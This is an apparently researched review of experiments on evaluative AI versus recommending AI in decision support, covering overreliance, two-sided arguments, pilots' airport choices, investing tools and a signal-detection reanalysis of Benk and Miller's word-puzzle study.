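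The study is therefore poor evidence for withholding a prediction. If anything, it suggests that experts are happy to see one as long as they have their own view to compare it with. To limit the effect on the infants' care, the hospital let the team show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so they already had a view. This order also avoids a problem with showing the AI's output first. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people defer more to an AI when they see its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

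The same safeguard means that the AI could not change any treatment decision, for better or worse. This is the only study of its kind with real patients and real specialists, but a clinician may be much more relaxed about a graph that arrives after the decision than about one that arrives before it.

Nine infants are also too few to test whether the clinicians' trust was justified. About nine in ten children in the programme turn out not to have cerebral palsy. At that rate, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine had it, and software that always gave a low risk would be right about eight of them on average. It would also agree with the clinicians most of the time, and so might well earn their trust. Since the team kept changing the application, the nine infants weren't even nine trials of the same design. (The calculation is not from the paper, whose subject is how developers find out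 what users need.)

Comparing a prediction with one's own assessment is a sensible check, but clinicians who trust the AI when it agrees with them will feel reassured when both are wrong and lose trust in it when it alone is right. Buçinca's meal experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because the people who trusted a system more did worse when it made a mistake.

The check is also weakest where the tool is supposed to be most useful. Specialists can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is one or two years old, but treatment works better if it starts before six months. The team recorded the videos at three months, when even a specialist has only a suspicion to compare with the AI's figure. The tool was also built partly because specialists are scarce outside the largest hospitals, so some families have to travel a long way to see one. A clinician in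 a small town would have the same graph as a specialist but much less experience to judge it by.

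## 2023 to 2026: written evidence in fact-checking, investing and flying

The clinicians who tried evidence for competing diagnoses worked mostly from images. Language models can present evidence in sentences, which are easier to read and believe than a chart. Several experiments since 2023 have given people written evidence for judging a claim or checking an answer. Two other experiments tested tools that support the user's own thinking about an investment or a flight.

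*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) keeps Miller's definition of an evaluative design. Few of the tools below fully meet it, so some of their results are much stronger evidence for or against the design than others.

### Arguments for both answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge the truth of 20 claims each, half of which were true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons.

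There were five groups of 16 people. One saw only the claim. A second also saw search results, which were ten Wikipedia paragraphs. A third saw ChatGPT's answer with a short explanation, and a fourth saw that answer and the search results. The fifth saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026, and its answers were right for 78% of the claims.

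| Share of claims people judged correctly | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61% | 49% |
| Explained answer | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Search results | 79% | 54% |
| Search results and explained answer | 87% | 43% |

Participants' error rate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong (overreliance) fell from 65% when they saw an answer with an explanation to 44% when they saw arguments for both sides. Underreliance rose from 13% to 27%. Both differences were statistically significant.

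Unlike the house-price experiment, this one included a no-AI control. Unaided people gave ChatGPT's wrong answer 51% of the time, so the explained answer made people more likely to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes, while the two-sided arguments did not. But the two-sided arguments also helped less on claims ChatGPT got right, raising accuracy by 12 percentage points over working alone, compared with 26 for the explained answer.

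Combining the two columns, people with two-sided arguments judged about 69% of all claims correctly, against the 74% that Si and colleagues report for the explained answer. The same break-even calculation as for house prices puts the two designs level when the AI is right 60% of the time. With 16 people per group, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 35% to 85%. (The 69% and the break-even are not from the paper.)

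Two-sided arguments were not significantly better than search results, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with search results but 1.0 minute with ChatGPT's explained answer. Compared with search results alone, showing both saved no time and made people 11 points less accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

The two-sided display comes close to an evaluative design, differing mainly in the source of its evidence. The tools for houses and skin lesions show how a model weighs features it has actually found, whereas ChatGPT was told to argue for each side, however weak the case. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth among baseball managers in career wins, but ChatGPT supported a false claim that he ranks third by repeating that ranking as though it came from Wikipedia.

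ChatGPT was also bad at arguing for the wrong side, which happened to help people. Sometimes both texts supported the same answer, and 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgments mentioned this kind of agreement. In another 42%, people compared how convincing the two sides were. A stronger model would presumably argue for the wrong answer more consistently and convincingly, so showing both sides might protect people less. A stronger model would also be right more often, which favours showing its answer.

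The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding the answer reduces overreliance and increases underreliance, as it did with house prices, but weaker evidence of how much people would gain from honest evidence for both sides.

A later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), replaced the two fixed texts with a live debate between two copies of GPT-4o and let participants question them. The comparison group questioned a single AI consultant that the researchers had assigned a side to argue. That side was not necessarily the model's own answer, so the consultant was not making a recommendation in the usual sense, and the comparison can't measure the effect of hiding one.

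### The same displays with a better and a worse AI

The house-price figures suggested that an evaluative design does better with a mediocre AI and worse with a very accurate one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, varied the AI's accuracy directly. Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People in pilot studies got about 80% of these right. Some participants worked with an AI that was right on 90% of the items and others with one that was right on 65%, and all knew their AI's accuracy.

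The recommending version named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The evaluative version, which Ma and colleagues call the Analyzer, highlighted words for and against all three categories. With the better AI, the recommending version made people more accurate (p < 0.001) and less likely to reject its correct answers. With the worse AI, the evaluative version reduced overreliance (p < 0.001). It also tended to make people more accurate, but this difference was not significant.

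This is the pattern to expect from a break-even of 76%, and it is the best direct evidence that the choice of design should depend on how good the AI is. Ma and colleagues tested only two levels of accuracy, so their results don't show where the break-even is. They also used a different model for each, so the worse AI gave worse evidence as well as worse answers.

Unlike a purely evaluative design, the Analyzer marked two of the three categories as likely, which ruled out the third and so revealed part of the AI's opinion. Participants in every group also answered before they saw any help, so the recommending version was a cognitive forcing design too. People who see a recommendation immediately might follow more of its mistakes, which would make the evaluative version look better by comparison.

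A third version always argued against the participant's first answer, even when the AI agreed with it. Participants using the weaker AI did significantly worse with this version than with the Analyzer. Constant criticism may help people whose first answer is wrong, but it also gives people a reason to abandon a correct answer.

### Documents next to a verdict

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions. Linked sources reduced overreliance on wrong AI answers, but people clicked on them only 22 to 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the documents on the same page as the AI's answer instead of behind a link.

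The study's 208 online participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, an open language model used two documents, which participants could open, to give a verdict of true or false and a certainty score. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. One group of 69 saw only the verdict and the score. Another 69 also read an explanation of the verdict, and the remaining 70 read an explanation of the certainty score, such as a passage in one document that contradicted the claim.

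Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. But in three trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. So the researchers instead asked participants whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

In the main experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. A similar share opened all the evidence in the income experiment when it was available on request. People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation to read. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% opened everything, compared with 83% in the group without one. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's verdict in 41%.

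Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Participants never said whether a claim was true, so the experiment has no measure of accuracy in the usual sense. If good decisions include both using a right prediction and doing more research on a wrong one, participants made them 69% of the time (calculated here from the published rates).

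That 36% is not comparable with the evaluative group's 53% overreliance in the house-price experiment, because participants there had to choose a price range, whereas here anyone in doubt could ask for more research without penalty. A journalist on a deadline would lose time by doing so.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped people assess the AI critically. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it because every participant saw the verdict and could open the documents. The documents also came unsorted, with no indication of which answer they supported. The results therefore can't show whether an evaluative design reduces overreliance, but they do remove the objection that people won't bother to look at the evidence.

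Participants who looked at the documents could still misjudge them. The researchers had left out the sources' names, so participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its format and language. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although anyone can put numbers in a document. People who trusted the AI more also tended to report using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29), so the users most likely to accept the AI's mistakes may also be the least likely to check for them.

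### How long checking takes

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured more carefully than most studies how much time and effort checking takes. They gave 162 online participants 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the answers were plausible mistakes that the researchers had asked a model to generate. One group of 54 checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation by a language model.

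The last two rows of this table are not in the paper. They follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates it reports, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
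| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people made very different kinds of mistake depending on what they were shown. Those with an AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while those with three paragraphs caught four out of five wrong answers but were more suspicious of the right ones.

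The explanation did badly partly because of how Irons and colleagues set it up. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to trust it.

The workload figures, which come from four of the six NASA-TLX questions, are more useful here. Checking against a few paragraphs took 28% less time than checking against the whole article and felt easier, so the effort of using evidence depends heavily on how much there is and who has to find the relevant part. For answers that combined several facts, however, accuracy was highest with the full article, and significantly higher than with the explanation, so selecting evidence saves work only if the selection includes what the user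 needs.

All three groups saw the AI's answer, and only the material for checking it varied, so these results don't measure what users lose when a recommendation is hidden. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who rarely opened the supporting material, so the times describe users willing to check.

### Comments on an investor's own plan

In the experiments so far, the AI chose what to show and the user reacted. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues reversed that order in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025). Their 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from 31 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share). They first did this without AI, then revised the portfolio twice, using a different AI tool each time.

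One tool, RecommendAI, listed funds to buy or sell when participants pressed a button. With the other, ExtendAI, participants first wrote down what they planned to do and why, and GPT-4o then inserted comments into their text. For example, it might point out that two biotechnology funds had a different focus and that holding both would spread the risk. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to avoid recommending particular funds.

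| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 8.6 min | 17.5 min |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

ExtendAI took participants twice as long as the AI that gave recommendations. Nearly all of the extra time went to writing, which took 8.4 minutes. Once they had the AI's comments, participants began trading slightly sooner than they did after reading a recommendation. Several found the writing annoying or struggled to put their strategy into words. Others thought the effort was worthwhile because it stopped them from investing on a whim.

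Participants examined more funds with ExtendAI and spread their money somewhat more evenly across countries, but slightly less evenly across industries. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and Reicherts and colleagues did no significance tests. They suggest that the drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied with RecommendAI may be a sign of overreliance, but the drop is weak evidence for this. The percentages amount to 18 and 9 people, and their satisfaction depended on two years of invented share prices, whereas both tools gave advice about long-term risk.

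In interviews, eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Those who liked recommendations found them easier to act on and a better source of new ideas, while some who disliked them felt excluded from the decision. One participant said of RecommendAI, "I gave the AI assistant more freedom than I usually would have." Another admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy" in ExtendAI's comments, and some found GPT-4o too positive. People who had worked out their plan in detail tended to gain the least, partly because they were reluctant to change it.

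As in an evaluative design, the user of ExtendAI proposes the hypothesis. But ExtendAI comments only on the user's plan and does not set out evidence for and against the alternatives, so a user who never thinks of a good option may never hear about it. ExtendAI also makes people write, which an evaluative design need not do, so the doubling of time shouldn't count against evaluative designs. The experiment can't show that evaluative designs reduce overreliance either, because an investment portfolio has no single right answer by which to identify the AI's mistakes.

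### Warnings for pilots

Pilots who can't land at their destination have to choose another airport, sometimes within minutes. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots through three such emergencies in a flight simulator. Every pilot had a tablet showing a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

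Each pilot used one of four versions, with eight pilots in each group. The plain version had only the table. The recommending version ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best. The third version, continuous support, highlighted possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight, including before anything had gone wrong, but made no recommendations. The fourth version provided continuous support and added recommendations once an emergency began.

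In the first two emergencies, an engine failure and a passenger's heart attack, nearly everyone chose the airport that the AI ranked first. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table did too, without ever seeing the ranking, so the researchers could infer almost nothing about the AI's influence from the high agreement.

The third emergency was a better test. A power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the AI's first choice was Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg would be heading for Hanover too, and the software didn't account for traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic as overreliance.

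| Pilots, out of 8 | Plain table | Recommending | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Recommendations clearly did harm compared with the plain table (p = 0.02). The advantage of continuous support over recommendations is much less certain. It is a difference of two pilots, and by a calculation not in the paper, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, but only one more pilot rejected Hanover because of traffic with continuous support than with recommendations. Their observations of pilots reasoning aloud are better evidence for the conclusion than these counts.

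Four pilots made this mistake without seeing a recommendation. A display can also steer people by what it emphasises, and this software had marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, the main alternative to Hanover. Pilots knew that the wetness was harmless, but many found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had drawn their attention to Hanover.

After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds faster with any of the three AI versions than with the plain table, and in all the emergencies they were no faster with recommendations than with continuous support. The timing began when pilots turned to the tablet to choose an airport, so it leaves out any time they had already spent studying the display in normal flight. Spending that time early is worthwhile for a pilot, because a minute matters much less while cruising than in an emergency, but a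 doctor who meets each patient for the first time has no such quiet period in which to prepare.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Six found the amount overwhelming. All 32 accepted the highlights, though seven stressed that a warning had to make sense to be useful. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

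Like an evaluative design, continuous support covers every option and leaves the choice to the pilot. But it highlights only reasons against an airport, and does so before the pilot has a decision to make. Zhang and colleagues see evaluative AI as one form of a broader approach that helps people with whatever part of a decision they find hardest. A doctor may need help weighing several diagnoses, whereas these pilots mostly needed help gathering the facts. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether balanced evidence for and against each airport would have kept more pilots away from Hanover.

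## 2026: equal accuracy, slower decisions and a shifted threshold for evidence

In an experiment published in March 2026, Benk and Miller again tested laypeople on short tasks with a purely evaluative design. Accuracy did not differ significantly between that design, three kinds of recommendation and no AI. People with the evaluative design took longest over each decision, while people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes. Benk and Miller call this lower threshold a "hidden bias", but it may have improved people's judgments, and it may have come simply from copying the AI.

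### Real themes and impostors

Benk and Miller start with an imaginary forensic investigation by two analysts, Laura and Sergio. Laura's software names a suspect, highlights evidence and gives a confidence score. Sergio's software doesn't name a suspect but lets him explore ambiguities and other interpretations of the files. Both analysts correctly pick the same suspect. Benk and Miller wanted to know whether people who perform equally well with the two kinds of software might still make different kinds of mistakes.

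Participants solved word puzzles instead. Each puzzle showed 16 words, including misleading cues, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. For example, if the theme were fish, "perch", "pike" and "sole" might belong together, or "sole" might be there because it goes with "heel" and "tongue" as part of a shoe. Participants who thought the theme was present also had to pick out the words that supported it.

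Benk and Miller prepared the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 and calibrated it to be right 70% of the time. They recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom and kept 290 after exclusions. Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it, in one of five groups:

- **No AI.**
- **Bare recommendation**, a yes or no from the AI.
- **Recommendation with explanation**, which also showed how uncertain the AI was.
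- **Recommendation with exploration**, in which people could also look into alternative interpretations.
- **Evaluative**, in which people explored evidence and uncertainty and saw no recommendation.

The exploration group is an unusual and useful addition. If people only need to see the alternatives, this group should do as well as the evaluative group, even though it gets a recommendation.

### Separating skill from caution

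Saying yes to a real theme is a hit, and saying yes to an impostor is a false alarm. Two people can be equally good at telling themes from impostors and still have different rates of both, because one of them wants more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint sounds and lights, turns the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into separate measures of skill and caution:

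sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(16%) is about −1 and Z(84%) is about +1.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), which Benk and Miller cite for their formulas, explains the reasoning. Every puzzle gives a person some impression of how strongly the theme is present. Real themes make a stronger impression on average than impostors, but the two ranges overlap. The person says yes when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from real themes and from impostors. The criterion is how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point midway between those averages. A criterion of 0 favours neither answer, a positive one means the person leans towards no, and a negative one means they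 lean towards yes.

Here are two invented participants:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Less cautious | 62% | 16% | 1.28 | 0.34 |

For the cautious participant, Z(50%) is 0 and Z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 and c is −0.5 × (0 − 1.28) = 0.64. The less cautious participant finds more of the real themes and mistakes more impostors for real ones, but is no better at telling the two apart. If half the puzzles have a theme, the cautious participant gets 70% right and the other 73%, so accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

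The formulas fully separate skill from caution only if the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal-width assumption in particular is doubtful, and that researchers can't test it with yes-or-no answers.

### Recommendations made people readier to say yes

The groups did not differ significantly in Brier score or in sensitivity. Benk and Miller don't give each group's score in the text, so "same performance", the phrase in their title, means only that they detected no difference. The criterion did differ:

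| | Shift in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 |
| Evaluative | −0.09 (not significant) |

The explanation made the shift larger, even though people also saw how uncertain the AI was. This fits Bansal's finding that explanations make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. Exploring alternatives did not reduce the effect of the recommendation. In the house-price experiment too, hiding the answer affected overreliance more than adding evidence about the other options did.

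Benk and Miller conclude that an evaluative design keeps people's threshold about where it would be without AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The evaluative group's shift has a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to +0.03, which includes the shift from a bare recommendation. Comparing those two groups directly would give a p-value of about 0.10. Only against the explained recommendation is the evaluative group's advantage clear. (These are rough calculations from the published standard errors, and Benk and Miller report none of them.)

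The measure is also crude for individuals. Suppose five of the ten puzzles in a phase have a theme. Someone who spots three of them instead of two lowers their criterion by 0.25, which is more than the average shift from a bare recommendation. The average shift therefore amounts to less than one extra yes per person in ten puzzles. With nearly 60 people in a group, an average change this small can still be statistically significant, but Benk and Miller want to repeat the experiment with more people and other tasks.

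Between training and test, participants who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further, while those with no AI or the evaluative design did not. Benk and Miller compare the recommendation to a "moving anchor". Perhaps people simply learned from the feedback in training that the AI was usually right.

Sensitivity rose in every group, and most in the evaluative one. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort people need to improve. Gajos and Mamykina's meal experiments are consistent with this, since people learned only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. But people in the evaluative group apparently still had the AI's evidence during the test, so they may have improved at reading it rather than at solving the puzzles. A final round without AI would have settled this.

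Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their participants were laypeople, some of whom knew more about this kind of puzzle than others. Those who knew more had higher sensitivity but not a different criterion, which shows that they were no more or less ready to say yes on average. To show equal susceptibility, Benk and Miller would have to report that a recommendation moved the criterion as much for these participants as for the others.

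### When a lower threshold helps

Calling the shift a bias implies that people's threshold without AI was the right one. In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) set out a different standard, which is the threshold that would bring the best results. It depends on how often each answer is true and on what each mistake costs. For the word puzzles it would be:

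best c = (1/d′) × ln [ (puzzles without a theme / puzzles with one) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If half the puzzles have a theme and both mistakes are equally bad, the expression in square brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best criterion is the neutral point. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 1.28 is about 1.26, so even the cautious participant in the example is too quick to say yes.

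A control group can fall far short of this standard. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which people distinguished high tones from low ones and earned four times as much for a correct "high". The best criterion was −0.4, which favours answering "high". People without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, so even the healthy controls were too cautious about answering "high".

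The same may be true of Benk and Miller's control group. Their regression starts from a criterion of +1.16, and each recommending design lowers it, which brings people closer to the neutral point. The +1.16 is probably not the control group's average, though, because that would mean the group hardly ever found a theme. Someone who never says yes has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0, for which Z is minus infinity. The most common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to count half a case instead of none. With ten puzzles in a phase, that gives such a person a criterion of at most about 1.28, only slightly above 1.16. The figure may instead describe a hypothetical person whose values for the regression's other predictors, such as age, are zero. Either way, Benk and Miller describe the unaided threshold as conservative, so the direction of the shift is clear.

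The paper doesn't report how many puzzles had a theme, so we can't tell whether the lower criterion helped. Lowering it from 0.64 to 0.34 would raise the hypothetical participant's accuracy from 70% to 73% if half the puzzles had a theme, but reduce it from 82% to 79% if only one in five did.

Outside the laboratory, the harm each mistake does matters at least as much. Laura's lower threshold is worrying because a false alarm accuses an innocent person, but a lower threshold might be welcome in a radiologist. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists used to disagree about the same X-rays partly because they had different thresholds. The remedy was for them to read all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. A recommendation that made people more willing to say yes could be useful on the first pass, as long as someone still did the second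 pass.

Benk and Miller are right that a threshold shouldn't move without anyone noticing. A forensic laboratory that has decided how much evidence it requires would want to know if new software changed that in practice, even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same. This is a reason to measure the threshold and set it deliberately, but not necessarily to keep the one people use without AI.

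### Copying would look the same

A lower criterion suggests that people demanded less evidence, but it could also result from people judging most puzzles as before and copying the AI on the rest.

Take the cautious participant again, with 50% hits and 10% false alarms. Suppose half the puzzles have a theme, and the AI is right on 70% of both kinds. It then says yes to 70% of the real themes and 30% of the impostors. If the participant copies the AI on a random quarter of the puzzles, the rates become:

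hits = 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55%

false alarms = 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%

The criterion falls from 0.64 to 0.46, a shift of about −0.19 before rounding. That is exactly what Benk and Miller found for the bare recommendation. Accuracy stays at 70%. Sensitivity falls from 1.28 to 1.16, a change that an experiment with so few puzzles per person could easily miss. So a quarter of answers copied from the AI would produce both the equal performance and the shifted threshold, although the participant's own standard of evidence never moved. (The calculation is not Benk and Miller's, and the rates are invented.)

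Copying is also a problem, but it is a familiar kind of overreliance that researchers can detect by counting how often people gave the AI's answer. Benk and Miller had all the AI's outputs and could have counted this, but they report no reliance rates.

Earlier research on automated target recognition gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people's own tendency to answer yes or no varied with whether the software was prone to false alarms, and telling them about the software's bias changed the effect. GPT-4 may have found themes more often than Benk and Miller's cautious participants did. If so, anyone who followed it even occasionally would say yes more often.

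An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using an AI that is equally accurate but leans towards no. If people's criterion then rises, they are following the AI. If it still falls, recommendations lower the standard of evidence, as Benk and Miller believe.

### Treating the AI's advice as the signal

In Benk and Miller's study, the "signal" is a theme in a puzzle. Much of their argument about human oversight comes from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* by Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), who instead apply signal detection to whether a person can spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Someone can be very ready to find themes and still be good at noticing when the AI is wrong, so a shift in that readiness is weak evidence about how well people catch the AI's errors.

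Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, follow Langer and colleagues in treating correct advice as the signal, so accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. They reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on topics from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, Berger and colleagues conclude that people took too little advice and were poor at telling good advice from bad. When an AI is more accurate than its users, the best criterion for accepting its advice is negative, which means a bias towards accepting it.

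The same formulas partly clarify the earlier comparisons of the two designs. The share of the AI's right answers that people agreed with serves as the hit rate, and overreliance serves as the false-alarm rate. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the published averages.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, recommending | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| House prices, evaluative | 0.61 | −0.39 |
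| Fact-checking, explained answer | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Fact-checking, arguments for both sides | 0.76 | −0.23 |

In both experiments, people agreed with the AI less readily when its answer was hidden, but they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones only in the house-price experiment. They did not improve in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where the two-sided display showed ChatGPT arguing for each side however weak the case. This contrast is shaky with 16 people per group, and calculating from group averages ignores differences between people. Still, we would expect it if evidence helps people judge an AI only when it reflects what the AI found.

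Berger and colleagues' own remedy is to use the AI's answer without showing it to people. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Applied to the existing data, this method beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse than showing advice, because people who judge independently often make the same mistakes as the AI. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But it uses the AI's correct answers without changing how people weigh the evidence, which is what Benk and Miller want to protect.

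### Why evidence takes longer

Participants took 48.5 seconds per decision with the evaluative design and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation, a difference of about six and a half minutes over 20 puzzles. The bare recommendation was the fastest of the five conditions, including the one with no AI.

People may be slower with the evaluative version because it gives them evidence to read, rather than because it leaves the choice to them. In the income experiment, Kornowicz found that people took just as long to use evidence with a recommendation as without one. The same explanation would fit the house-price experiment, which also appeared under the title *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). Its recommending version included a chart of evidence, and people took about as long with it as with the evaluative version.

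Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, because everyone in their analysis saw a recommendation and only the evidence varied. Their 283 participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Compared with the suggestion alone, that final choice took 1.9 times as long with the relevant facts highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text, although all three formats presented the same kind of information. The exact multiples are uncertain, partly because they tested the chart and the text in a later round with a different AI.

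Measured decision time also depends on when the timer starts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and the timer started only once it was complete. By this measure, only the extremely persuasive explanations clearly slowed people down. Neutral ones added little time, presumably because people had done most of their reading before the timer started. None of the explanations changed accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

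Reading doesn't fully explain Benk and Miller's result. Their evaluative group was the slowest, slower even than the groups that had a recommendation with an explanation or with alternatives to explore. Benk and Miller don't give times for those groups, so the gap may be small. One likely reason for the gap is that people use a recommendation to decide when to stop. Spillner and colleagues' participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. The study also hid an instruction in one explanation to check whether people were reading. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it, and in every case the AI had just agreed with them.

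An evaluative design removes this shortcut because it doesn't show people whether the AI agrees with them. But reading for longer did not guarantee a better answer in Spillner's study. People were right 75% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds, compared with 67% when they took more than twenty, probably because they spent longer on the harder cases.

Benk and Miller asked participants about workload at the end but don't give the result in the text, so it is unknown whether the extra time felt like extra work. People do word puzzles for fun, so participants may not have minded spending 20 more seconds on each. A radiologist who spent 20 more seconds on each of a hundred images would finish more than half an hour later.
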